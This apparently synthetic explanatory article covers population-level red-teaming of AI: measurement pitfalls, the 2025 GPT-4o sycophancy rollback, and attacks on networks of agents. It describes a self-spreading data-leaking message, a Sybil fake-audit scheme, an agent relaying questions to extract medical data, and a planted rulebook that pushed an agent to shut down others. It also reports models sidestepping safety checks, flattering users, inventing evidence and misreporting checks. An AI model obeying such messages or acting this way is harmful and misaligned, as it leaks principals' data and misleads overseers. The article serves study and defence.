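# Population-Level Red-Teaming of AI: Testing How Many Users and Systems Interact over Time

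## What testing one model shows and what a population adds

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for ways a system can fail or be made to fail. It can take place before or after a product's release, and members of a red team usually play an adversary trying to get something from the system that its makers do not want it to give. Most red-teaming of artificial intelligence (AI) tests a single model, the trained program that turns a user's text into an answer, and often only a single exchange with it. Population-level red-teaming, which is newer and less settled, looks for failures that arise when many people or many AI systems use, copy, influence or attack one another over time. Researchers have not agreed on a name for it, and several groups have proposed overlapping ones.

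*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams that played attackers against classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same work. AI developers took up the practice in earnest after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that the practice lost something as it changed from questioning a whole plan to looking for flaws in a model.

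### How a model-level test works

Model-level testing means testing one AI model by its responses to chosen inputs, apart from the setting in which people use it. Its commonest product is a number, the attack success rate, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the parts that go into it. The testers begin with a list of harmful requests. They alter each one with a trick, for instance a suffix telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", and send it to the model. A judge, who may be a person but is often a word-matching program or another model, then marks each answer 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it did not. For $n$ requests $P_i$, an alteration $\tau$, a model $L$ and a judge $J$, the rate is the average mark:

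$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big)$$

The rate is simple to calculate but easy to misread. Suppose an attack works one time in twenty. If the testers allow ten independent tries per request and count a success when any of them works, the rate rises from 5% to 40%, though the model is the same. Chouldechova and her co-authors therefore want testers to state what the rate is meant to estimate: which requests, which attackers, how many tries, and what counts as harm. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, using a more extreme example. A team that writes one successful jailbreak (an input meant to get round a model's safeguards) and stops there will report a failure rate of 100%. If the team also tries 99 jailbreaks that do not work, it will report 1%, even though the model has the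 same weakness.

Careful tests of a single model can still show how it compares with other models and whether a safeguard helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, covers single harmful requests, harmless requests on sensitive topics (to see whether the model refuses too much) and conversations of several turns. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but its answers improved with the safety instructions used on Anthropic's own website. OpenAI reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also compares the two models on difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers.

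A developer can rerun a test of a single model on every new version. When the model fails, the developer has the exact input that caused the failure and can work on a fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rates red-teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities but particularly difficult where several AI systems interact, because failures often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory.

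### From the model to the system to the population

The system is a level between the model and the population. Wang and his co-authors use the word for a product together with its monitoring, its engineers, its users and whatever else it touches. A system can do harm that no test of the model would catch. Their example is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions with tools. The agent may safely create and save a sensitive image, and it may safely send email, but it does harm if it emails that image to the wrong people. *X-AgentRed* (2026) automates the search for such combinations in personal agents that use several online services. It maps what each tool needs, what it changes and what damage it could do, then uses the map to build scenarios in which a user makes an ordinary request and the services together cause harm.

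Population-level red-teaming searches for failures that arise from many users or AI systems acting together or over time. It measures aggregate effects, which are changes across a whole group, such as a change in a rate, the spread of opinions or a market price. One aggregate measure is prevalence, the share of conversations or users for which something occurs in a given period.

| | Model-level testing | System-level testing | Population-level red-teaming |
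|---|---|---|---|
| **What testers examine** | One model's answers to chosen inputs | A model with its tools, filters, data and monitoring in one deployment | Many users, many AI systems or both, in contact or side by side |
| **Adversary** | A tester playing a malicious user | A malicious user, a planted document or tool, or nobody | One attacker, a coordinated group, or nobody |
| **Time span** | One message to one conversation | One task, or a series of sessions | Many rounds of a simulation, or days to months of real use |
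| **Measure** | Share of attacks that succeed | Share of tasks that end in harm; attacks that the monitoring missed | Prevalence, speed of spread, joint failures, shifts in a group's opinions or behaviour |
| **What counts as a finding** | An input that produces a forbidden answer | A chain of permitted steps that ends in harm | A harm to or within the group that tests of its members one by one would miss or badly understate |

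The boundaries between the columns are not sharp, so five agents that divide up one company's paperwork could go in either of the last two. A workable rule is to call a failure population-level if the harm changes when each member stays the same and only the number of members, how they mix or who is in contact with whom changes.

### Four differences between a population and one conversation

A fault too rare to show up in most tests of a model can still occur many times a day when enough people use it. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety checks and, in very rare cases, starting helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. At a rate of exactly one in ten thousand, a test with a thousand prompts would find nothing about nine times out of ten, and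 testers would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A service that handled ten million completions a day would produce about a thousand cases daily. These figures are only an illustration, since engineers inside an AI company give a model different work from the public's and the rate may differ in public use. A fault like this occurs within one conversation, so a large enough test of one model would find it. But nobody can judge whether a one-in-ten-thousand fault matters without knowing how many times it occurs across the population.

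Other effects accumulate over time. Someone might talk to a companion chatbot every evening for six months and gradually stop seeing friends. If each reply was kind and within the rules, a judge marking the replies one at a time would find no violations. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, mention a similar hypothesis, that isolation from overuse of technology may show only after frequent exposure and in the gaps between sessions. This is hard to test because lonely people may also seek out chatbots. Accumulation also helps attackers. According to Wang and colleagues, models trained to withstand single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns.

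Effects can also pass from one user or system to the next. Suppose that everyone in a large firm has an agent that reads and sends mail, and an outsider sends one of them a message with a hidden instruction to forward it to ten colleagues. If one agent in five obeys, each agent that obeys recruits two more on average, and the message spreads until most of the agents receiving it have already seen it. If one in twenty obeys, each recruits half an agent on average, and the message soon dies out. Testing a single agent would show a compliance rate of 20% or 5%, but not that the message begins to spread widely somewhere between those rates. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) notes that Microsoft Research has studied such risks in a network of over a hundred agents. Trust can spread among people in a similar way. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people may trust a system more where their friends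 and colleagues all use it.

Testing a population can also show whether many systems fail in the same cases. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects one in ten suitable applicants. If the programs err independently, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same model with the same instructions, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing one employer's software cannot distinguish them. A tester has to measure how many more joint failures occur than independence would predict. Attackers can also exploit this sameness, because a jailbreak based on a general principle will work on many products at once.

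### Competing names

Majumdar and his co-authors divide red-teaming into micro, macro and meta levels. The micro level is the model. The macro level follows one AI system within one organisation's project, from the first idea, when a red team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all, through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. Only the meta level covers a population. It concerns risks that emerge from the interplay of components, organisations and surroundings, and the authors ask red teams to map the feedback loops between agents, between agents and people, and between agents and their environment. They also ask for attention to "second-order effects", such as changes in users' behaviour or in the workforce, and for a clearing house that would send reports of a flaw to everyone whose systems might share it. These are proposals. They report no test at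 the meta level and concede that the tools for tracing risks across components have yet to be built.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses the term "cascade" for problems that develop across the AI supply chain, the series of firms and components between a general-purpose model and its user. In its example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental-health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the whole as a crisis, and another model writes a reply to match. A passing complaint becomes a formal report in the employer's files, even though every component did roughly what its maker intended. An audit of the model alone would miss this, and an audit of the finished application might detect the result but still be unable to trace its cause,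 since no single firm can see the whole chain. The paper distinguishes the component cascade, in which effects compound from part to part, from the stakeholder cascade, in which different firms control different parts and responsibility gets lost between them.

The example is invented and they ran no audit, so the argument shows a gap in current methods but doesn't measure how much harm those methods miss. A cascade inside one application is also closer to a system-level failure. It becomes a population-level failure when hundreds of applications use the same crisis classifier.

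An older scheme, by Weidinger and her co-authors at Google DeepMind, divides evaluation into three layers. For misinformation, testers at the capability layer check whether a model produces false statements. At the human-interaction layer, they study whether people who read those statements believe them, and at the systemic-impact layer, whether public knowledge or trust in the media changes. The systemic layer also includes harms too small to detect in individual interactions and the sameness that results when everyone uses similar systems. Weidinger and her co-authors reviewed the evaluations they knew of by October 2023 and found that tests at the upper two layers were rare. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) maps the coverage and gaps of such work by developers and outsiders. Systemic impact is a broader category than population-level red-teaming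 because it includes studies of the labour market and of data centres' water use, which don't search for failures.

*Ecology of AI Agents* proposes "ecological red teaming" for cases in which the number of agents can grow. "Public red teaming", the subject of *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), concerns who does the testing. If a thousand members of the public each attack a model in their own chat window, they are a population of testers, but they are still testing one model.

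### What practitioners do, and how wide the term should be

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of hostile prompts for language models. Nineteen worked on single messages and three on conversations of several turns. When creating data, the interviewees did not design it for a target population such as teenagers or older adults, and they mostly did not ask "risk for whom". Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts and judged the work by its success rate and breadth of coverage. None had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

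The sample limits what anyone can conclude from this. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students and only three came from industry. The researchers recruited through public datasets and papers, so the study captures almost none of companies' private testing. Anthropic's multi-turn tests show that at least one large developer tests more than single messages. The finding is therefore best read as describing published, mostly academic work. That work still matters because others reuse its datasets and adopt the idea of harm built into them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also cite research in which certain models became 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English, which gives some idea of what single-message testing can miss.

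Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI argue that red-teaming needs clearer targets before it widens. They want red teams to test products against written safety specifications before taking on abstract social biases or ethical principles, because harm depends on how a product is used. A model that helps novelists may need to write a violent scene that a children's mathematics tutor should refuse, so no general test for "harmful content" suits both. With a specification, testers know what counts as a breach and how to measure it. Wang and colleagues add that spending on AI safety is tiny compared with spending on capabilities, and that a small field should focus on work whose results lead to repairs.

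This argument is strong against vague tests but weaker against tests of populations. The same paper calls for monitoring whole histories of use, because some harms build up over long interactions, and it names conflict and miscoordination among agents as a source of new failures. It also grants that testing against a developer's policy may not capture the risks AI poses to society at large. The main difficulty is that nobody is responsible for some population-level harms. In the hiring example, each of the ten employers could write a sensible specification and meet it, and none of the ten reports would mention the applicants who were shut out. Somebody has to write a specification for the group, which means deciding what is acceptable, and no product manager is in a position to decide that. Wang and colleagues are right that people will disagree about that judgement.

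*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success. In some, testers short of time kept returning to the same risk because it gave easy results. The 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times, but its definition did not specify which flaws to look for, who should look for them, or what should happen to the findings. The paper concludes that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater". Practitioners also disagree about what the term covers. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at contracting firms described red-teaming as a simulated attack to detect technical risks, while a risk manager described it as an advance check that an AI would not produce harmful content.

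If the term "red-teaming" already covers too much, applying it to whole societies could make it meaningless. To avoid this, the term is best reserved for work in which someone tries to make a stated population fail in a stated way, and says beforehand which result would count as failure. A study of AI's effect on wages, for example, is valuable economics, but calling it red-teaming would add nothing.

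### What a deliberate search adds

Monitoring records harm that has already happened to real users, and social scientists usually estimate the average effect of an exposure on the people they sampled. A red team can instead choose the conditions it tests. With the mail agents, it would vary how many colleagues each agent can reach and the wording of the hidden instruction until it found the point at which the message starts to spread. It could do this in a closed test network before any firm had suffered an outbreak. With the ten employers, an average over all applicants would hide those whom all ten programs reject, so the red team would look for these applicants and then for the detail in their applications that causes the rejections.

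Because a red team hunts for bad cases, the share of bad cases it finds doesn't show how common they are. Chouldechova and colleagues define an attack success rate as an estimate of the chance of success for one specified distribution of attacks, and a team that keeps whatever works is no longer sampling from such a distribution. A red team can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but measuring how common it is requires counting cases in ordinary use.

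Wang and colleagues want red teams to attack the monitoring itself, by trying to finish a forbidden task unnoticed. They also call for ways to detect one person behind many accounts. If a monitor flags any account that makes five suspicious requests in a week, an attacker could split a hundred such requests evenly over fifty accounts. Each account would make only two, and the monitor would flag none of them. Figures on past misuse would not reveal this weakness, because they come from the same monitor that missed the requests.

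## Setting up a test: the population, the harm and the comparison

A worry about a whole population usually starts out too vague to test. Suppose the makers of a companion chatbot that holds 10 million conversations a week suspect that it draws some users away from their friends and relatives. Determined critics and defenders of the chatbot could each interpret almost any data in their own favor. Before testing the suspicion, the makers have to decide whom they are worried about, how the harm would happen, whether anybody is trying to cause it, how long it would take, what to count, what to compare it with, and which result would mean that the chatbot had failed.

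### From a worry to a written plan

Testers should define the population precisely. "Our users" could mean everyone who opened the app last week or only the people who talk to it every night, and the nightly users could be harmed while the average user is fine. Testers should also name the groups that the harm would hit hardest, such as teenagers, the recently bereaved or people prone to delusions. These groups are often so small that a random sample misses them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so a random thousand users would include one or two. Testers have to recruit more people from these groups on purpose and report their results separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for users under 18, with dedicated tests in six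 areas that include emotional reliance and eating disorders.

The suspected mechanism is the series of steps that would lead from the product to the harm. For example, the chatbot may side with a user who complains about a friend, the user may feel better and return the next evening, and after some weeks the user may stop trying to settle quarrels with the friend. Testers can check each step. If the chatbot takes the friend's part as often as a sensible acquaintance would, they can reject this explanation without running a three-month study. A mechanism can also involve users affecting one another. If the company trains the chatbot on users' ratings, the users who enjoy agreement will change the answers that everyone else gets.

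The companion chatbot case has no attacker, so a test that looks only for malicious users would miss the problem. Where there is an attacker, the plan should state how many accounts and tries the attacker gets, and whether they can read the replies and adjust. In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI gives attackers several attempts and counts the defence as successful only if it stops every one.

How long the test needs to run depends on how the harm develops. One evening is enough to see whether the chatbot takes sides, but a loss of friends would take months to show.

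For the outcome, the team could count bad conversations, defined as those in which the chatbot urges a user to withdraw from someone who has done the user no harm. The last condition is needed because telling someone to leave a violent partner is good advice. The result also depends on whether the team counts users or messages. OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment in 0.15% of weekly users but in only 0.03% of messages, and a company could truthfully publish either figure. The team should try out its definition on several judges before counting, because judges will disagree. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. The team should also distrust any measure that rises with the benefit as well as the harm. People may come back to a chatbot every day because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it,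 and counting daily returns does not distinguish between these reasons.

Comparing users with non-users would mislead here, since lonely people may be more likely to sign up. The previous version of the chatbot is a better comparison for judging an update, but it shows only whether the harm has changed. If the old version was already harmful, an equally harmful new one will pass. The plan also needs an absolute limit, such as no more than 100 bad conversations a week. No statistical method will produce that number, so somebody has to choose it and be ready to defend it.

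All of this should be written down and dated before the first result comes in, a practice called preregistration. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give a candid example in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. To forecast how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave, their method has it answer real conversations that users had with an older model. For GPT-5.4 they registered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, a measurement window from 7 to 21 days after release, the simpler forecasts they hoped to beat, and the statistical tests. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they improved the method and registered new forecasts. They later corrected two mistakes in their registered figures, both of which had favoured their method.

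The results did not support the main hypothesis, which was that the method would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model. The method did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but without the registered plan, readers could not have known that this was never the main comparison.

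### How many clean trials are enough

The limit of 100 bad conversations a week determines how much testing the chatbot needs. Suppose that testers run 3,000 independent trials and every one is clean. If the true rate of bad conversations is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that the result leaves open is the one at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

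$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of n independent trials produces the harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one in 1,000. At 10 million conversations a week, that still allows 10,000 bad ones. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. To rule out more than 100 a week, testers need a bound of one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 clean trials.

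The rule holds only if the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scripts run 100 times each, and a given script nearly always turns out the same way, the testers have in effect tested only 30 situations and the bound is close to 10%. The rule also requires the judge to detect every bad conversation, and if the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles.

Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 replies from real use for unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three alone would have let them rule out any rate above about one in 233,000. But they assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once, so the lowest rate they could rule out was about one in 35,000.

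The rule also requires the trials to be a random sample of real use. Prompts chosen to provoke failures are not a random sample, so they can make a product look worse than it is. They can also make it look better, because real failures may happen in conversations that no tester thought of. On OpenAI's difficult prompts, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had a failure rate of 0.0% for extremist content, yet Williams and colleagues found that the rate in real use was 0.8 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all the material from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations.

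So 300,000 trials without a failure on the makers' own scripts would put an upper bound on the chatbot's failure rate for those scripts, but not for a user who has not left the house in a month and is having their two-hundredth conversation with it. Replaying real conversations comes closer to actual use, though OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

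### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

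OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

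Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. Offline evaluations, which score answers to a fixed set of messages, generally looked good, but none of those in the release process tracked sycophancy. An A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their responses with other users', suggested that people liked it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but their concern was more about tone and style, and by OpenAI's account the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the users who had tried it were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

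The rollout to ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week, began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

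*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and is more critical of the company. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily. Three said that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. This is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that testing had not flagged the problem, unless the company did not count that discussion as testing. If the employees are right, OpenAI went ahead despite a clear warning. The late-March version it restored was also a flawed baseline, since Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic.

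The A/B test missed the problem because it had no outcome measure for sycophancy. With a larger test, more users would have liked the update and OpenAI would have been surer of the wrong answer. A longer test wasn't needed to detect the flattery, which users noticed within two days, although it would take a much longer one to show whether people came to depend on a flattering chatbot. Writing down the mechanism would have pointed to the missing measure, because anyone who asks how a reward for users' approval might go wrong will soon think of a model that seeks approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had described this risk in 2021 and that Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

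A written definition of failure would also have helped, by settling in advance what to do when testers were uneasy but the figures were good. OpenAI says that the safety evaluations that could block a release at the time dealt mostly with malicious users, but this harm involved none. If sycophancy had been measured, comparing the April version with the March version might have shown that April's was worse, but only an absolute limit could have shown that March's was already too sycophantic.

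OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release, to give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases to try models on volunteers first. By August 2025 it was measuring sycophancy directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on a fixed set of messages of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less among paying users. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it makes a good score weaker evidence, because the model may have learned to satisfy the grader.

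In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. By June 2026 it had begun replaying real conversations before releases. A replay in April 2025 would have produced the flattering answers before any user saw them. Someone would still have had to look for flattery, although OpenAI's current audit of replayed answers for unforeseen misbehaviour might have detected it.

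### Who should be on the team

The testers who thought the model felt off were right, but the company released it anyway. More prompts would not have exposed this weakness, because it lay in how the company weighed its evidence. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. It describes the usual exercise as four steps: gather some critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out bad behaviour, and use the evidence to fix the model and test later ones. Drawing out bad behaviour nearly always means writing prompts. Singh and colleagues want red teams to also examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it. Military and security red teams already work this way, and researchers who studied the Three Mile Island accident and the loss of the space shuttle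 Challenger found that ordinary routines had contributed to both.

For the companion chatbot, the team needs an engineer who knows what the training rewards and which figures the managers watch, since the mechanism behind the harm may start there. It needs at least two clinicians to define a bad conversation, because clinicians often disagree. It needs a statistician when it chooses the comparison, because later analysis can't replace a comparison group that nobody recruited. A specialist in attacks is less important here than in most red teams, but would become essential if the chatbot could read users' email or receive messages from strangers.

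The team also needs people from the groups at risk, and some of their relatives, who may notice that someone is withdrawing before that person does. Singh and colleagues ask whose interests a red-teaming exercise protects and who defines bad behaviour. They object that public events let people judge only systems that companies have already built. People who have relied heavily on a chatbot should therefore join while the team is choosing the harm and the limit, because if they join later to write prompts, the company will already have decided what counts as harm to them.

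At least one member of the team should report to someone who can delay the release and whose success does not depend on the product's growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Testers whose managers are pursuing such a target will find it hard to report that daily use is part of the harm. A team this broad is slow and expensive, and a small firm may have to borrow half its members. A firm that has to cut the team should keep a clinician and the engineer who knows the reward signals, because without them the team may measure the wrong thing.

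### Matching the question to a method

The choice of method depends on the question. Usage records do not show how users would have fared without the product, so testers often need more than one method. The makers of the companion chatbot could count bad conversations in their records, but they would need an experiment to learn whether the chatbot causes people to lose friends.

| Type of question | Method | Example | What it leaves open |
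|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone make a harm spread from one agent to others? | Attack on a live network of agents | Send one mail agent a hidden instruction to forward a message, then count the agents that obey | How often real attackers will try |
| What do agents do to one another when nobody attacks? | Observation of agents | Let purchasing agents from several firms bargain for weeks and record any collusion | Whether other agents, under other rules, would do the same |
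| What might happen in conditions too rare or dangerous to try on people? | Simulation | Have AI models play isolated users over three simulated months | Whether real people would react in the same way |
| How often does the harm occur in real use? | Usage records | Count bad conversations in a random sample, or replay old conversations with a new model as Williams and colleagues did | What caused the harm, and what users did after they closed the app |
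| Does the product cause the change? | Experiment | Assign people at random to different versions and follow them, as in the month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention | Harms too rare or too slow to appear during the trial |

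## Attacking a network of AI agents

When agents that work for different people can message one another, an attacker who reaches one may be able to reach the rest. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an attempt to find out what an attacker could do in such a network. It is a useful example because the network was already running and the attacks depended on contact between agents.

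The platform was internal to Microsoft and had over 100 agents. Each acted for a human principal, and some principals had more than one agent. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several GPT-5-class models, with different instructions and memories. A timer woke each agent every few minutes, so it could act without anyone asking it to. Agents could post on a public forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, pay one another and trade goods. They also voted on one another's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. The platform imposed a 30-minute wait between posts and capped tool use. By the time of the attacks, the agents had built up relationships over weeks of conversations, as well as reputations that an attacker could exploit.

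### Four attacks on one platform

The simplest attack aimed to collect private data from many agents with a single message. The researchers sent it to one agent in a test group of six, each of which had access to its principal's wallet. The message, presented as a game, told the agent to hand over private data and then pass the instructions on to another agent of its choice. All six agents complied. After being passed on six times, the message returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used more than 100 model calls at the expense of the victims' principals. The message acted as a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Most worms exploit a software flaw, but this one relied only on agents doing what other agents asked.

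Less than a week later, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) stated that such messages had spread through more than 100 agents. The original report describes a test group of six agents on a platform of more than 100, so the larger figure looks like a mix-up and six is the better figure to use.

In another attack, the researchers tried to ruin one agent's reputation without risking the attacker's own. They manipulated a second agent into posting a false warning about the target on the forum, then nudged a few others to upvote it and comment. The second agent's human had neither written nor approved the warning. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of them, more than a third, and the other 41 averaged fewer than five each. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the target had been probing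 for access permissions. An agent that called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes. Votes made the warning more visible, which attracted more agents and more invented evidence.

A cautious agent may check a strange request with somebody else, and the researchers exploited this too. They registered three accounts with official-sounding names, and each wrote to the same victim about a fictitious audit. Each message named the other two accounts as fellow auditors, so a victim that tried to confirm the story with them was asking the attacker. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds, then named five agents it had really corresponded with and summarised each conversation, with times and message counts. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions.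 Some agents refused, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research reports that "many" complied but gives no number.

In the remaining attack, the researchers reached the victim agent only through another agent. A principal had entrusted the victim with details of a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a pharmacy and an emergency contact. The researchers assigned the intermediary an invented role that gave it a reason to ask questions. It wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the researchers' words, so a filter searching for their wording would have found nothing in the messages the victim received. Over five messages, the victim disclosed all four details, which the intermediary reported back.

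### What the logs have to contain

An investigator with only one agent's log would struggle to recognise these attacks. For the worm, the log would show one leak and one forwarded message, but not that five other agents had done the same. The log of an agent that commented on the false warning would appear to show it joining a popular thread. The audit victim's log would show three parties in agreement, and the investigator would need the platform's registration records to learn that one person controlled all three. In the questionnaire attack, the victim's log would appear to show a helpful colleague.

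Microsoft Research concludes that no single agent can see the whole of such a chain. That is slightly too strong for the questionnaire, because the single intermediary's log would contain the attacker's request, the victim's answers and the report back. The conclusion would hold if there were two intermediaries.

The platform therefore needs a common record of every message's sender, recipient, full text and time to the second. The exact time matters because three supposedly independent auditors writing within eight seconds of each other is suspicious in itself. The record should also cover votes, tool calls, private data that an agent reads, changes to its memory or instructions, and account registrations. Knowing which incoming message led to which outgoing one would be most useful, but this is also the hardest information to get. Matching texts won't work when an agent rewrites a request,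 and an agent that wakes to a dozen unread messages may act on several at once. Asking the agent is not enough either, since one agent in the audit attack reported a verification that, according to the system logs, it had never carried out.

Such a record is a target for attackers, because it puts everyone's private messages in one place. Microsoft owned the whole platform, so it could keep the record itself. If the agents belonged to different firms, the firms would have to agree on who kept it and who could search it.

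### A defence that nobody planned

Some agents became harder to fool during the exercise. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its principal's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post on the forum. Other agents later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents adopted its norms before being attacked.

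Microsoft Research did not run a comparison network without the manifesto, so the cause of the refusals is uncertain. The shared language suggests that agents had read the manifesto, but they might have refused anyway after seeing other agents discuss the attacks. A controlled experiment makes it more plausible that the manifesto caused the refusals. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. In one set-up, agents met in pairs and kept their files between meetings but lost their conversation history. Adding a one-paragraph warning to an agent's instructions stopped almost all the spread, even when the researchers evolved new messages to defeat it. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to clean up its own files.

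This complicates repeat tests. If testers attack a network, install a safeguard and attack the same agents again, any drop in successful attacks may be due to the safeguard or to the manifesto. The order of the attacks matters for the same reason. Testers should save a copy of the whole network before the first attack, including memories, forum posts and votes, and start each run from that copy, with the safeguard in some runs and without it in others. They should also leave one network running, because a norm may fade as new agents arrive and the manifesto moves down the forum.

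The manifesto spread much as the false accusation did, through a popular post that other agents took up. An attacker who can turn a forum against an innocent agent could presumably also get the forum to adopt a bad rule.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Something close to that happened in a smaller exercise. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents and trying to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a permanent memory, an email account and access to a chat server. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. One researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to help write a constitution for its chat server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added harmful rules. Ash followed them, trying to make other agents shut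 down and removing people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being told to. Shapira and colleagues say this extended the attacker's control, but they don't describe anything the second agent did as a result.

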